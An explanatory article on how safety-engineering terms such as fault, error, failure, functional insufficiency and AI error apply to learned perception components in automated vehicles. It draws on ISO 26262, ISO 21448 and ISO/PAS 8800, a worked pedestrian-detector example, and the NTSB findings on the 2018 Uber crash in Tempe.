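# What counts as an error in an AI component, and how it differs from a fault or a failure

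## What do fault, error and failure mean in safety engineering?

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic control systems, such as an airbag that inflates without a crash. Engineers in this field explain an accident by working backwards. The system did not do its job (a failure) because some value or state in it was wrong (an error), and that value or state was wrong because the system had a defect (a fault). Engineers developed this scheme for circuits, which wear out, and programs, which people write line by line.

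The terms fault, error and failure are harder to apply to software that learns its behaviour from data, such as a program that detects pedestrians in car camera images. Such a program can miss a person in the road even when its processor works perfectly and its code contains no mistakes. Standards bodies have therefore added terms such as functional insufficiency, output insufficiency and AI error. How much these add depends on how much the original three already cover, and the definitions of those three are imprecise in places.

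Imagine a car with automatic emergency braking. Its camera delivers thirty images a second. For each image, a pedestrian detector lists the people it finds, with a position and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each. It leaves out any candidate that scores below a threshold of 0.5. A braking module uses the list to calculate whether anyone is in the car's path and, if so, applies the brakes.

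### The definitions

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the general standard on functional safety, IEC 61508, from which individual industries derive their own. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adapted it for road vehicles as ISO 26262, and Part 1 of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) defines the terms. The definitions below are slightly shortened.

| Term | IEC 61508-4:2010 | ISO 26262-1:2018 |
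|---|---|---|
| Fault | An abnormal condition that may reduce or remove a unit's capability to perform a required function | An abnormal condition that can cause an element or an item to fail |
| Error | A discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the true, specified or theoretically correct one | The same |
| Failure | The end of a unit's ability to perform a required function, or its operation in any way other than as required | The end of an element's intended behaviour because a fault has shown itself |

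ISO uses "element" to mean any identifiable part, from a whole system down to one software unit. An "item" is the system, or combination of systems, that provides a vehicle function, here emergency braking. Regulators outside the car industry use some of the same words differently.

The OPC Foundation, which publishes a communication protocol for industrial automation, reprints the IEC's entries in a glossary, with a note under "error" that errors do not necessarily result in a failure or a fault. The note's origin is uncertain because the Foundation credits the whole entry to IEC 61508-4 in that glossary, but in a later one it credits the definition to the IEC's general dictionary and marks the notes as additions. The point is uncontroversial either way, since many wrong values are never used.

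An error is a gap between two values, and the definition allows the second to be the true, specified or theoretically correct value. All three are 0.5 for the detector's threshold, but the true and specified values can differ for its list. The true list contains everybody in the road, whereas a specification may require the detector to find only a certain share of them.

The two definitions of failure also differ more than they seem to, because only ISO's includes a cause. Under the IEC's, a unit that doesn't operate as required has failed, whatever the reason. An investigator who takes ISO's wording literally has to find a fault before calling the event a failure. However, a note in Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a help page for its safety-analysis software, distinguishes performing a function "as required" from performing it "as specified". It treats the first as the stronger condition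 and concludes that an incorrect specification can produce a failure.

Even glossary writers can confuse a failure with a fault. FAME's *Failure* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded taxonomy for automated driving, follows ISO's definition closely but then describes a failure as "any fault in the system" that keeps a vehicle from completing its journey.

### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published in 2004 by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, explains how a fault can lead to an error and an error to a failure. A system delivers a service to its users, who may be people or other systems, and the service is correct when it does what the system is for. A failure is the event in which correct service becomes incorrect. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause"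 of an error. The cause is "adjudged or hypothesized" because every cause has causes of its own, and somebody has to judge where to stop tracing them.

A fault can sit in a system for years without causing an error, and Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant. It becomes active when the component receives an input that triggers it, which they call the activation pattern. The active fault produces an error, and further computation can spread it, because correct operations on a wrong number give more wrong numbers. If one of these errors reaches the component's interface, the component delivers an incorrect result and has failed.

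The component's failure is only the start of trouble for whatever uses its output. To the receiving component it is a fault, an external one, which introduces an error there, and the sequence begins again one level up:

fault → error → failure of the detector = fault for the braking system → error → failure of the braking system

Part 10 of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), which contains guidelines, describes the same step, where a failure of the component is a fault in the item. We therefore have to say which system we mean before we can call an event a fault or a failure. The guidelines add a last step outside the car. Only some failures of the item are hazards, because an accident also has to be possible in the surroundings; for example, emergency braking that fails on an empty road harms no one.

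Many errors never cause a failure. The system may overwrite the wrong value before using it, or never need it. Designers also add redundancy to stop errors from causing failures, and Avižienis and colleagues point out that systems usually have some unintended redundancy, which may have the same effect. An error that no mechanism has detected is called latent, and a system can run with latent errors for a long time.

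### Random hardware faults and systematic faults

ISO's guidelines trace failures to random hardware issues, systematic hardware issues and systematic software issues. The ILO Encyclopaedia also separates random from systematic causes. It distinguishes wear and tear, which causes failures at random times, from mistakes people make when they specify and design a system. The distinction matters because engineers can estimate a failure rate for wear but not for such mistakes.

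Hardware failure rates are usually given in FIT, where one FIT is one failure in 10⁹ hours of operation. Under the common assumption of a constant rate λ, the probability that a part fails within t hours is 1 − e^(−λt). A chip rated at 100 FIT has a λ of 10⁻⁷ per hour. If it is used in a car that runs for 8,000 hours over its life, the probability that it fails in that time is about 0.08%, or roughly 800 failures in a fleet of a million cars. The manufacturer can't predict which cars will be affected, but it can compare the figure with a target and, if the figure is too high, buy a better chip or add a second one.

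If a million cars run the same program, a mistake in it is present in all of them. Because software does not wear out, ISO's guidelines class every software fault as systematic, along with hardware faults that originate in design or specification. Engineers can measure how often the conditions that trigger a particular mistake arise, but that rate depends more on traffic and weather than on the product, and it stops mattering once the mistake is corrected. The IEC accordingly defines a systematic failure as one that is deterministically linked to its cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation.

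Engineers counter systematic faults with written requirements, reviews, tests traceable to the requirements, and independent audits. The automotive safety integrity levels, which run from A to D, with D the most stringent, largely indicate how much of this work a function needs. According to the guidelines, ISO replaced the IEC's levels mainly because the IEC states them as probabilities. ISO kept numerical targets only for random hardware failures.

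### A flipped bit

Suppose a cosmic ray strikes the memory chip that holds the detector's threshold. The chip stores 0.5 as 32 binary digits, eight of which encode a power of two. If the strike flips the last of those eight, the stored number becomes 1.0.

The fault is the strike, and the error is a detection threshold of 1.0 where the specification has 0.5. While the road is empty, the detector correctly outputs an empty list, and the error stays latent. Then a woman steps off the kerb. The detector gives her a score of 0.91, which is below the threshold, and leaves her off the list. The detector has now failed. The braking module has no defect, but it receives an empty list, which is an external fault for the module. This fault produces an error in the module's record of the road ahead, which now shows a clear path. When the car drives on without braking, the whole item has failed. Restarting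 the car would reload the correct threshold from permanent storage and erase the evidence of the error.

If the particle had hit the last of the 32 digits, the threshold would have become about 0.50000006. That is also an error, but it would almost certainly not have caused a failure. Designers can also keep errors from causing failures by using memory that stores extra check digits and uses them to restore a flipped digit.

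Engineers normally count a bit flip caused by radiation as a random hardware fault, and they can estimate its rate like any other. But it fits the IEC's definition awkwardly, because the IEC defines a random hardware failure as one that results from a degradation mechanism in the hardware. A memory cell struck by radiation has not degraded and can still store the next number correctly. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, called the definition incomplete and gave the example of stray photons hitting a bit in memory. Avižienis and colleagues classify radiation as a natural fault from outside the system, which covers this case. They compare it to an intrusion by a hacker, with missing shielding as the weakness that lets it in.

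Sources also differ on whether the flipped bit is a fault or an error. Engineers commonly call it a "soft error", and Avižienis and colleagues use the term for errors that intermittent faults produce. FAME's *Fault* (2025), which cites ISO's vocabulary, describes soft errors as a kind of transient fault. The two usages are compatible once the level is clear, since an error at the level of the memory is a fault at the level of the detector, but readers have to check which level each document means.

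### Swapped coordinates

The detector lists each person's position in the image as a column and a row. In the code that handles night-time images, a programmer has written the two in the wrong order. A man at column 960 and row 600, near the middle of an image 1,920 columns wide, goes into the list at column 600 and row 960, well to the left of the car's path.

This fault is dormant by day. Its activation pattern is a night-time image with a pedestrian in it, and the error is the pair (600, 960) in memory. The detector fails when it delivers that pair to the braking module. As with the empty list, the braking module works correctly on wrong input. It calculates that the man is standing on the pavement and does not brake. From the detector's interface onwards, events are much the same as with the flipped bit, and an investigator with only the braking module's records might struggle to tell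 which of the two had happened.

The two faults need different remedies. A second computer running the same program would protect the car against a particle strike, because two chips seldom suffer the same strike at the same moment. It would not protect against the coordinate mistake, since both computers would swap the coordinates and agree on the result. Avižienis and colleagues note more generally that identical channels can tolerate physical faults because hardware components fail independently, but a reproducible development fault calls for channels with separate designs. Preventing the mistake takes less work. A programming language that treats rows and columns as different types of quantity would have rejected the line, and a single night-time test with a dummy at a known position would have exposed it.

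### Learned components

In practice, the detector is a learned component, a part of the system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Nobody has managed to write rules that pick out pedestrians in all their clothes and postures, so developers collect many road images, called the training data, and people draw a box around every pedestrian in them. These boxes are the labels.

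The detector itself is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers in it, its weights. Write f_w(x) for its output on the image x when the weights are w, and y for the label of that image. A penalty ℓ measures how far the output is from the label. Training is a search for weights that make the average penalty over the N training images small:

(1/N) · Σᵢ ℓ(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

It matters for safety that this formula is an average, because its value can be small even when the penalty on a few images is large. It also matters that the formula includes only the images the developers collected. To find out how the detector will do on others, they test it on labelled images that they kept out of the training. The code that carries out the calculation is short and conventional, and programmers can check it like any other code. They can't check the weights in the same way, because no line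 of a requirements document corresponds to any one weight.

A pedestrian detector can be wrong in two ways. A false negative is a pedestrian it misses. A false positive is a detection where there is nobody, for example when it mistakes a blowing plastic bag for a person and the car brakes hard in front of a lorry. Raising the detection threshold makes the detector report fewer bags but miss more people, and lowering it does the opposite. Developers normally choose a value that keeps both numbers tolerable, though on real streets neither is likely to be zero.

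Both numbers also depend on where the car drives. Developers specify the conditions an automated system is designed for, such as road types, speeds, weather and light, and call these its operational design domain. They try to collect training and test images that represent the domain, but even a short description such as "urban roads, day and night, light rain" covers so many different scenes that it is hard to photograph them all.

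### A missed pedestrian with nothing broken

On a rainy evening, in conditions well inside the operational design domain, a man in a long dark poncho pushes a wheelbarrow across the road. The detector gives him a score of 0.31, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so it leaves him off its list of detections and the car does not brake. Investigators later find no corrupted memory. The code computes the function its designers intended, and the weights are the ones that passed the release tests, in which the detector found 98% of pedestrians and was required to find 97%.

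When the detector leaves a pedestrian off its list, the rest follows as usual, with the system wrongly treating the path as clear and the vehicle failing to brake. The missing entry is an error when the list is compared with the true state of the road, but it may not be one under the specification, because a detector required to find 97% of pedestrians is allowed to miss this one. It is harder for investigators to identify the fault, the link in the chain that comes before the error.

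The weights are an obvious candidate for the fault, but "abnormal condition" is an odd description of numbers that training was supposed to produce. The fault may instead lie in the training images, which included hardly any ponchos, or in the detection threshold. The car would have braked at a threshold of 0.3, but the developers chose 0.5, knowing that some detections would be lost. Avižienis and colleagues class such choices as non-malicious deliberate faults, which generally result from trade-offs and are often recognised as faults only after the system has behaved unacceptably. They also include faults in the specification. A service can comply with its specification and still be unacceptable to its users, in which case the specification did not describe what the system was for. Avižienis and colleagues concede that such failures can be "subjective and disputable".

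On their account, an investigator will nearly always find a fault, because the fault is whatever cause the investigator settles on. Under ISO 26262, if there was no abnormal condition, there was no fault and therefore no failure, even though the car hit a man it had the equipment to avoid. ISO's guidelines state that they do not address nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing in it is faulty. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers that. It includes both hazards due to failures and hazards due to functional insufficiencies, which are insufficiencies of specification or performance (ISO, 2022). The collision with the man in the poncho can be classed as a hazard of the second kind without anyone having to say which link was the fault.

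## What are functional insufficiencies, output insufficiencies and triggering conditions?

ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that a vehicle function is safe as long as it does what its designers intended. That assumption works better for an airbag than for an emergency braking system, which can not detect a man in a poncho even when nothing is broken. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers the hazards that this assumption leaves out.

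Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. According to ISO, such hazards can arise because a function can't perceive its surroundings correctly, handles variations in its sensor input poorly, or makes decisions that differ from what people expect. ISO adds that these factors are particularly relevant to machine learning.

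The standard covers emergency systems and every level of driving automation, from help with steering or speed to a car that drives itself everywhere. It does not cover older functions such as airbags and stability control, which engineers already have trusted ways to test. ISO published a preliminary version in 2019 and reworked the definitions for the 2022 edition, partly to clarify how one event in the causal chain leads to the next. The definitions may change again, since ISO has listed the standard as due for revision since October 2025.

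### The two kinds of functional insufficiency

An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when certain conditions activate it. A performance insufficiency is a technical limitation that does the same, such as a sensor with too short a range or a processor that is too slow.

Either kind can belong to the whole vehicle or to one of its elements. ISO's example for the whole vehicle is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one in front. If the specification of that distance is incomplete, the car may follow too closely even though the system carries out its instructions perfectly. For elements, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, use an object detector to illustrate both kinds. The detector has an insufficiency of specification if its developers chose a detection range too short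 for the roads where the car will drive, and a performance insufficiency if it detects too few of the obstacles in front of it.

ISO is inconsistent about whether a whole vehicle can have a performance insufficiency. The standard's scope mentions performance insufficiencies only for elements, but a note to the definition of functional insufficiency allows them at vehicle level too. For an example at vehicle level, suppose a car recognises obstacles 60 metres ahead, drives at 100 km/h and can brake at 6 m/s² on a wet road. It needs about 64 metres to stop, even if it brakes at once. The camera and the brakes may each be adequate for their type, and the shortfall appears only when they are combined. We could also blame the specification for allowing 100 km/h on a wet road, which would make this an insufficiency of specification.

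The missed man in the poncho raises the same difficulty. The detector's inability to recognise him is a performance insufficiency. But ISO treats any requirements that engineers derive from the specification as part of it, which would include the requirement to find 97% of pedestrians. If 97% is too low for safe driving, that requirement is an insufficiency of specification, and both kinds of insufficiency contributed to the same miss.

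Both kinds are defined by their consequences. A weakness that has not yet been shown to contribute to hazardous behaviour is only a "potential" functional insufficiency. The definitions also cover weaknesses that leave a system unable to handle foreseeable misuse by the driver.

### From insufficiency to harm

Like a dormant fault, an insufficiency can have no consequences for years. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a driving scenario that activates the insufficiency. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system on a motorway that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The system's performance insufficiency is its poor accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance made it misidentify the sign. Several conditions can build up gradually before anything happens.

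When a triggering condition activates an insufficiency in an element, the element delivers an output insufficiency. ISO explains "output insufficiency" only in a note, not among its definitions, although the term is central to the causal model. For the man in the poncho, the triggering condition is probably the combination of the rain, the dark poncho and the wheelbarrow, and the output insufficiency is the list that omits him. Czarnecki and Kuwajima would include the man himself in the triggering condition, because the detector can miss him only if he is there.

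An output insufficiency contributes to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, such as a failure to brake. If an element's insufficiency can lead to such behaviour directly, ISO calls it a single-point functional insufficiency. If it does so only together with insufficiencies in other elements, it is a multiple-point one. For example, a car that brakes if either the camera's list or a separate radar's list shows a person would drive on only if both missed the person. Insufficiencies of the whole vehicle, once activated, result in hazardous behaviour without any element having delivered an inadequate output.

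Hazardous behaviour creates a hazard, a potential source of harm. Whether anyone is hurt depends on the rest of the scenario and on whether someone regains control in time. Czarnecki and Kuwajima separate the conditions that affect the system's input from those that turn its behaviour into harm. For example, an obstacle's colour can affect only the camera image, while road grip can affect only how the encounter ends. The presence of an obstacle affects both.

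A driver's misuse of a system can contribute to harm directly or indirectly. If a driver switches on a motorway function in a town and the car drives through a stop sign, the misuse is direct and can itself be a triggering condition. If a driver falls asleep while an assistance system steers, the misuse is indirect, because it leaves nobody to correct the system but doesn't make the system behave worse. ISO describes a car with a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. Harm then requires an inattentive driver and two triggering conditions, one that makes the car follow a wrong path and another that makes the camera fail to detect the driver's inattention.

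### The fault chain and the insufficiency chain

The steps correspond roughly as follows.

| Fault chain | Insufficiency chain | The man in the poncho |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Functional insufficiency | The detector recognises too few people in unusual clothing |
| Activation pattern | Triggering condition | A man in a dark poncho crosses with a wheelbarrow in the rain |
| Error, then failure of the element | Output insufficiency | The list of detections leaves him out |
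| Failure of the item | Hazardous behaviour | The car does not brake |
| Hazard | Hazard | The car may hit him |

The match is closest at the bottom of the table. ISO took its definition of hazard from ISO 26262 and replaced the word "malfunctioning" with "hazardous", so the definition no longer requires a malfunction.

The third row fits less neatly because it pairs one term with two. As its name suggests, an output insufficiency has reached the element's interface, so it corresponds to a failure in the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues. But ISO 26262 uses "failure" only for events caused by a fault, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima treat an inadequate output as an error in ISO 26262's sense.

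The terms in the first row also differ in that a fault only has to be able to cause a failure, while a functional insufficiency by definition contributes to hazardous behaviour. The swapped coordinates in the detector's night-time code would be a fault even in a car that was never driven at night. To conclusively identify a functional insufficiency, however, engineers have to know how the rest of the car uses the detector's output and which scenes the detector will meet on the road, as well as inspecting the detector itself. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults, a reading that engineers still dispute, but justifies the separate standard on the grounds that they require different measures.

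### Sixteen types of output insufficiency

An outside observer can rarely tell which insufficiency produced a wrong output, because that takes detailed knowledge of the car's hardware and software. Outputs are easier to observe, so *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) classifies output insufficiencies rather than their causes.

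The researchers began with more than 2,500 disengagements from the reports that companies filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles for 2021. A disengagement is an event in which a test car stops driving itself or its driver takes over. Insufficiencies caused five times as many of these as faults did. Because the reports varied in detail, the researchers also watched 32 videos of road tests, a little over ten hours of driving by cars of nine brands. Many of the cars had a screen that displayed what the system had detected and planned to do. The researchers compared the screen with the road and could spot, for instance, a traffic light missing from the display.

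They found 71 driving scenarios with output insufficiencies and judged 62 of them safety-critical, meaning that a collision or hazardous situation could have followed if the driver had not intervened or other road users had behaved differently. They sorted the insufficiencies into 16 types in four categories:

- **World model (eight types):** a wrong position for the car itself, a wrong map, a missed object, a "ghost" object that isn't there, an object with the wrong position or size, an object in the wrong class, a wrong estimate of where the car can drive, and a wrong prediction of an object's path.
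- **Traffic rules (two types):** a misread sign, light or lane marking, and a breach of a rule such as right of way.
- **Motion plan (three types):** a plan that is counter-intuitive, one that is indeterminate, and one that is unsafe.
- **Operational design domain (three types):** a wrong classification of the weather, the road or the traffic.

Insufficiencies in the world model and the motion plan were the most common types in both the reports and the videos. The researchers judged world-model outputs against ground truth, the actual state of the road. They had no such reference for motion plans and relied on human intuition, so a plan could count as insufficient because it seemed too cautious. Their usage is broader than ISO's, under which an output insufficiency contributes to hazardous behaviour or to an inability to deal with misuse.

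The five-to-one ratio is less certain than it looks. Fu and colleagues counted a disengagement as a fault only where the company clearly reported one, and in the videos they inferred the absence of faults from the absence of warnings. A programming mistake like the swapped coordinates triggers no warning and would appear on the screen as an object in the wrong position, one of the 16 types. The researchers also caution that companies published some of the videos and may have chosen flattering ones, which would have made insufficiencies look rarer than they are.

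In a further experiment, Fu and colleagues ran three driving programs, Apollo, Autoware.Auto and openpilot, through identical simulated traffic at a crossroads. They counted 42 output insufficiencies, of which 23 were missed objects. Openpilot missed 17 of the 23, but its developers had designed it for motorways. The programs did not always go wrong in the same situations. Apollo, the most capable of the three, detected one cyclist only after he had crossed the car's path, whereas Autoware.Auto detected him as he reached the crossroads. Some objects were missed because an overloaded graphics processor dropped video frames. Fu and colleagues call the shortage of computing power a triggering condition, although it could equally be the performance insufficiency, with the busy scene as the triggering condition.

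### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the northbound side of a four-lane road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

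The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car. The system detected the woman with radar 5.6 seconds before impact, and then with lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification and predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle, no predicted path | None |
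| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object, stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle, stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle, moving along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle, stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle, moving along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
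| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Alert sounded, gradual slowdown planned |

The car slowed slightly before the emergency because it was approaching a right turn, not because of the woman it later hit. The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

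The vocabulary of ISO 21448 fits much of what happened, although the standard did not exist at the time and covers production vehicles, which this was not.

#### Specification

Uber's software predicted an object's path partly from a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle in a lane, for example, the goal was to continue along the lane. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, because the designers had made no provision for people crossing elsewhere. This is an insufficiency of specification in an element, much like ISO's example of a system that can't handle an unusual road sign because its specification omitted the sign. The insufficiency was also foreseeable, since Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, the operators said they met them routinely, and the company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

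A second rule made matters worse. Whenever the system reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. As the table shows, the system repeatedly treated the object as stationary just after observing it move towards the vehicle's lane.

The braking rules were insufficiencies of specification for the whole vehicle. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³, the system delayed its response for one second. Uber introduced this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If the collision was still unavoidable within those limits after the delay, the system sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

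ISO lists limited actuation as an example of a performance insufficiency, but Uber's car was technically able to brake harder than Uber's limits allowed. Police determined that it could have braked at an average of 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) on that road. The limit on how quickly braking could increase was especially restrictive. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact when the system recognised the emergency.

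#### Performance

The unstable classification is the best candidate for a performance insufficiency, because the system could identify pedestrians in general but never identified this one. The NTSB gives two explanations that point to different kinds of insufficiency. In its account of the recorded data, it attributes the misclassification to the pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk and to a design that did not consider jaywalkers, which would be a specification insufficiency. In its analysis, it cites the difficulty of identifying objects, a challenge for any automated driving system, which would be a performance insufficiency.

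Neither the classification nor the rules for predicting paths would necessarily have led to the crash on its own. If the software had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, it might have used her observed movement to predict that she would cross, even without assigning her a goal. If it had kept her earlier positions, it would have had evidence of her movement however it classified her. If perception and prediction count as separate elements, the two problems look like multiple-point functional insufficiencies.

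#### Outputs and triggering condition

The output insufficiencies include what Fu and colleagues call wrong object classifications, wrong (predicted) object trajectories and an unsafe planned trajectory. The unsafe trajectory was the system's plan, 1.5 seconds before impact, to steer around a moving object as if it would stay still. A missed object is not among the insufficiencies, because the system tracked the pedestrian until impact.

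"Bicycle" is the most debatable of them. There was a bicycle, and the system reported its position correctly, but because of the class it predicted that the bicycle would travel along the lane. The NTSB accepts only "pedestrian" as correct. The last prediction correctly put her in the car's path, which was what mattered for braking, although the class was still wrong. From then on, the car's behaviour was hazardous mainly because of the braking rules.

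The triggering condition certainly includes a person crossing outside a crosswalk, and the bicycle probably contributed to the changing classifications. It is less clear whether darkness was part of the condition. She became visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact, but radar and lidar had already been tracking her for more than three seconds.

Uber's later changes also support treating most of the rules as insufficiencies of specification, because Uber could correct the rules by rewriting them. The system now considers jaywalking a possible goal, keeps an object's history when its class changes, and brakes hard even when it can only reduce the severity of an impact. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the simulated car correctly identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. However, this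 was the company's own simulation, and because it tested several changes together, it can't show how much the better classification contributed.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, because it used the same radar frequencies as Uber's system and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising commands from the two systems. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system active and ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Driving without that protection, or an equivalent, is arguably another insufficiency of specification at vehicle level, though it didn't cause any single element to give a wrong output.

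#### The operator

NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. In ISO's model her inattention would be indirect misuse, which can't cause the hazardous behaviour. ISO classes the inability to control a hazardous event as a contributing factor to harm, not its source, which is almost the reverse of NTSB's order. A camera recorded the operator throughout the trip but gave no automatic warning, and Uber seldom reviewed the recordings. We could call the missing warning an insufficiency of specification, but the decision not to watch the recordings was a management failure, which has no obvious place in ISO's definitions.

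## How does the automotive AI standard define an AI error?

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) defines an AI error as an error in the output of an AI element, whether an insufficiency, a systematic fault or a hardware fault caused it. The standard extends two older ones to AI. ISO 26262 covers elements that malfunction, and ISO 21448 covers elements that work as designed but not well enough. An AI component can go wrong in either way, and the car may fail to brake in both cases.

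The ISO document is a PAS, or "publicly available specification", which is less formal than a full International Standard. Its definition of an AI error is harder to get because the document costs 227 Swiss francs and the free preview ends just before the definitions. The table of contents shows that the definitions of root causes, errors and failures take up about a page. Readers without the paid text have to infer what "AI error" means from the introduction, the scope and the work of engineers who have used the document.

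### What ISO/PAS 8800 covers

The document applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It concentrates on machine learning but does not exclude other methods. Its scope depends on its definition of an AI model as a construct that generates inferences or predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, quote this definition and find it helpful because it clearly separates AI models from programs that only follow predefined rules. It includes both learned models and older expert systems that reason over a knowledge base. Nolte and colleagues consider the definition in the EU's AI Act so broad that it could include any sufficiently complex rule-based program.

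An AI system is an item or element that uses at least one AI model, and it usually contains conventional software too. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains which standard applies to each part. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system as a whole and the models inside it. ISO 26262 still covers the rest of the vehicle function and any conventional components within the AI system, such as code that prepares camera images. In the emergency braking example, the pedestrian detector is an AI system. ISO/PAS 8800 covers its trained function f_w, while ISO 26262 covers the code that writes each person's column and row into the list.

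For malfunctions, ISO adapts ISO 26262 to AI. The August 2024 final draft of the AI standard referred only to the parts of ISO 26262 on system development, software development and supporting processes, but the published text refers to the whole series, which also has a part on hardware.

ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 21448's treatment of insufficiencies and applies it more widely. ISO 21448 covers only functions whose safety depends on awareness of the surroundings. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance, which ISO/PAS 8800 covers but ISO 21448 does not.

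ISO/PAS 8800 can also matter for functions that ISO 26262 treats as uncritical. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, describe a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but only on motorways. If the car's perception software mistakes a road beside the motorway for the motorway, the car offers the feature where it isn't safe. Their ISO 26262 analysis assigns no integrity level to this event, since the driver is responsible for using the feature in the right place. Their ISO 21448 analysis finds a hazard that could cause severe injuries. They conclude that AI components need an ISO 21448 analysis whatever their integrity level, and that developers should follow ISO/PAS 8800 if that analysis finds a hazard.

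### Three sources of AI errors

According to ISO, the document deals with risk from "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements". *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for Britain's national standards body, attributes AI errors to functional insufficiencies, random hardware failures, or systematic faults in the execution platform, meaning the hardware and software that run the model. These causes match the effects in ISO's list, and the earlier pedestrian detector example includes one of each.

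| Source | Example | Wrong output | Relevant standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | The model recognises too few people in unusual clothing | The list leaves out the man in the poncho | ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Systematic fault | The night-time code swaps columns and rows | The list puts a man in the wrong place | ISO 26262 |
| Random hardware fault | A particle strike raises the threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 | The list leaves out a woman | ISO 26262 |

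An AI error can come from conventional code. The swapped coordinates were a programmer's mistake in such code, and they count as an AI error only because the code is part of an AI system and affects its output.

Using one term for such different problems makes sense because whatever receives the output often can't tell them apart. Skoglund and colleagues discuss a learned component that estimates how much charge is left in an electric car's battery. Like an ordinary sensor's reading, its estimate can go out of range, be wrong by a constant amount, get stuck at a plausible value or oscillate. Suppose the estimate is ten percentage points too low. The cause could be a damaged memory cell, a mistake in the code that converts units, or training data from new batteries only. Whatever the cause, the charger may overcharge the battery, which in the worst case releases gas into the passenger compartment.

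Skoglund and colleagues protect the car with a simple, non-AI monitor that can block the estimate if the battery's voltage or temperature suggests danger. It works regardless of what caused the error. However, they warn that a monitor must be able to intervene however the complex component fails. Otherwise engineers still have to show that the AI component itself meets some of the safety requirements, and for that they need to know the cause, because new training data won't repair a faulty memory cell.

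The boundaries between the three sources are also less clear than they look in the table. Suppose a bug in the training program silently discards every image taken at night. The car's computer runs the resulting model correctly, but the detector misses people after dark. The bug looks like a systematic fault, yet it is not in the execution platform, and its result looks like a functional insufficiency. ISO devotes a separate clause to confidence in the software tools used to build AI models. An investigator can still call the missed pedestrian an "AI error" before deciding how to classify the bug.

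### From root cause to output

About four pages of ISO/PAS 8800 cover the causes of errors, including a chain of cause and effect, classes of root causes and a classification of errors by their impact on safety. ISO states that the causal model concerns the sources of functional insufficiencies, and uses it to derive safety requirements and measures to reduce risk. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) presents an earlier academic model with the same focus. In that model, insufficiencies cause erroneous outputs when certain inputs expose them, and faults in the execution platform are left to standards such as ISO 26262.

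Skoglund and colleagues look for root causes in the AI system's safety requirements, the datasets and the model's design. UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a dataset that lacks a class of animal, so the car misses the animal or mistakes it for something else.

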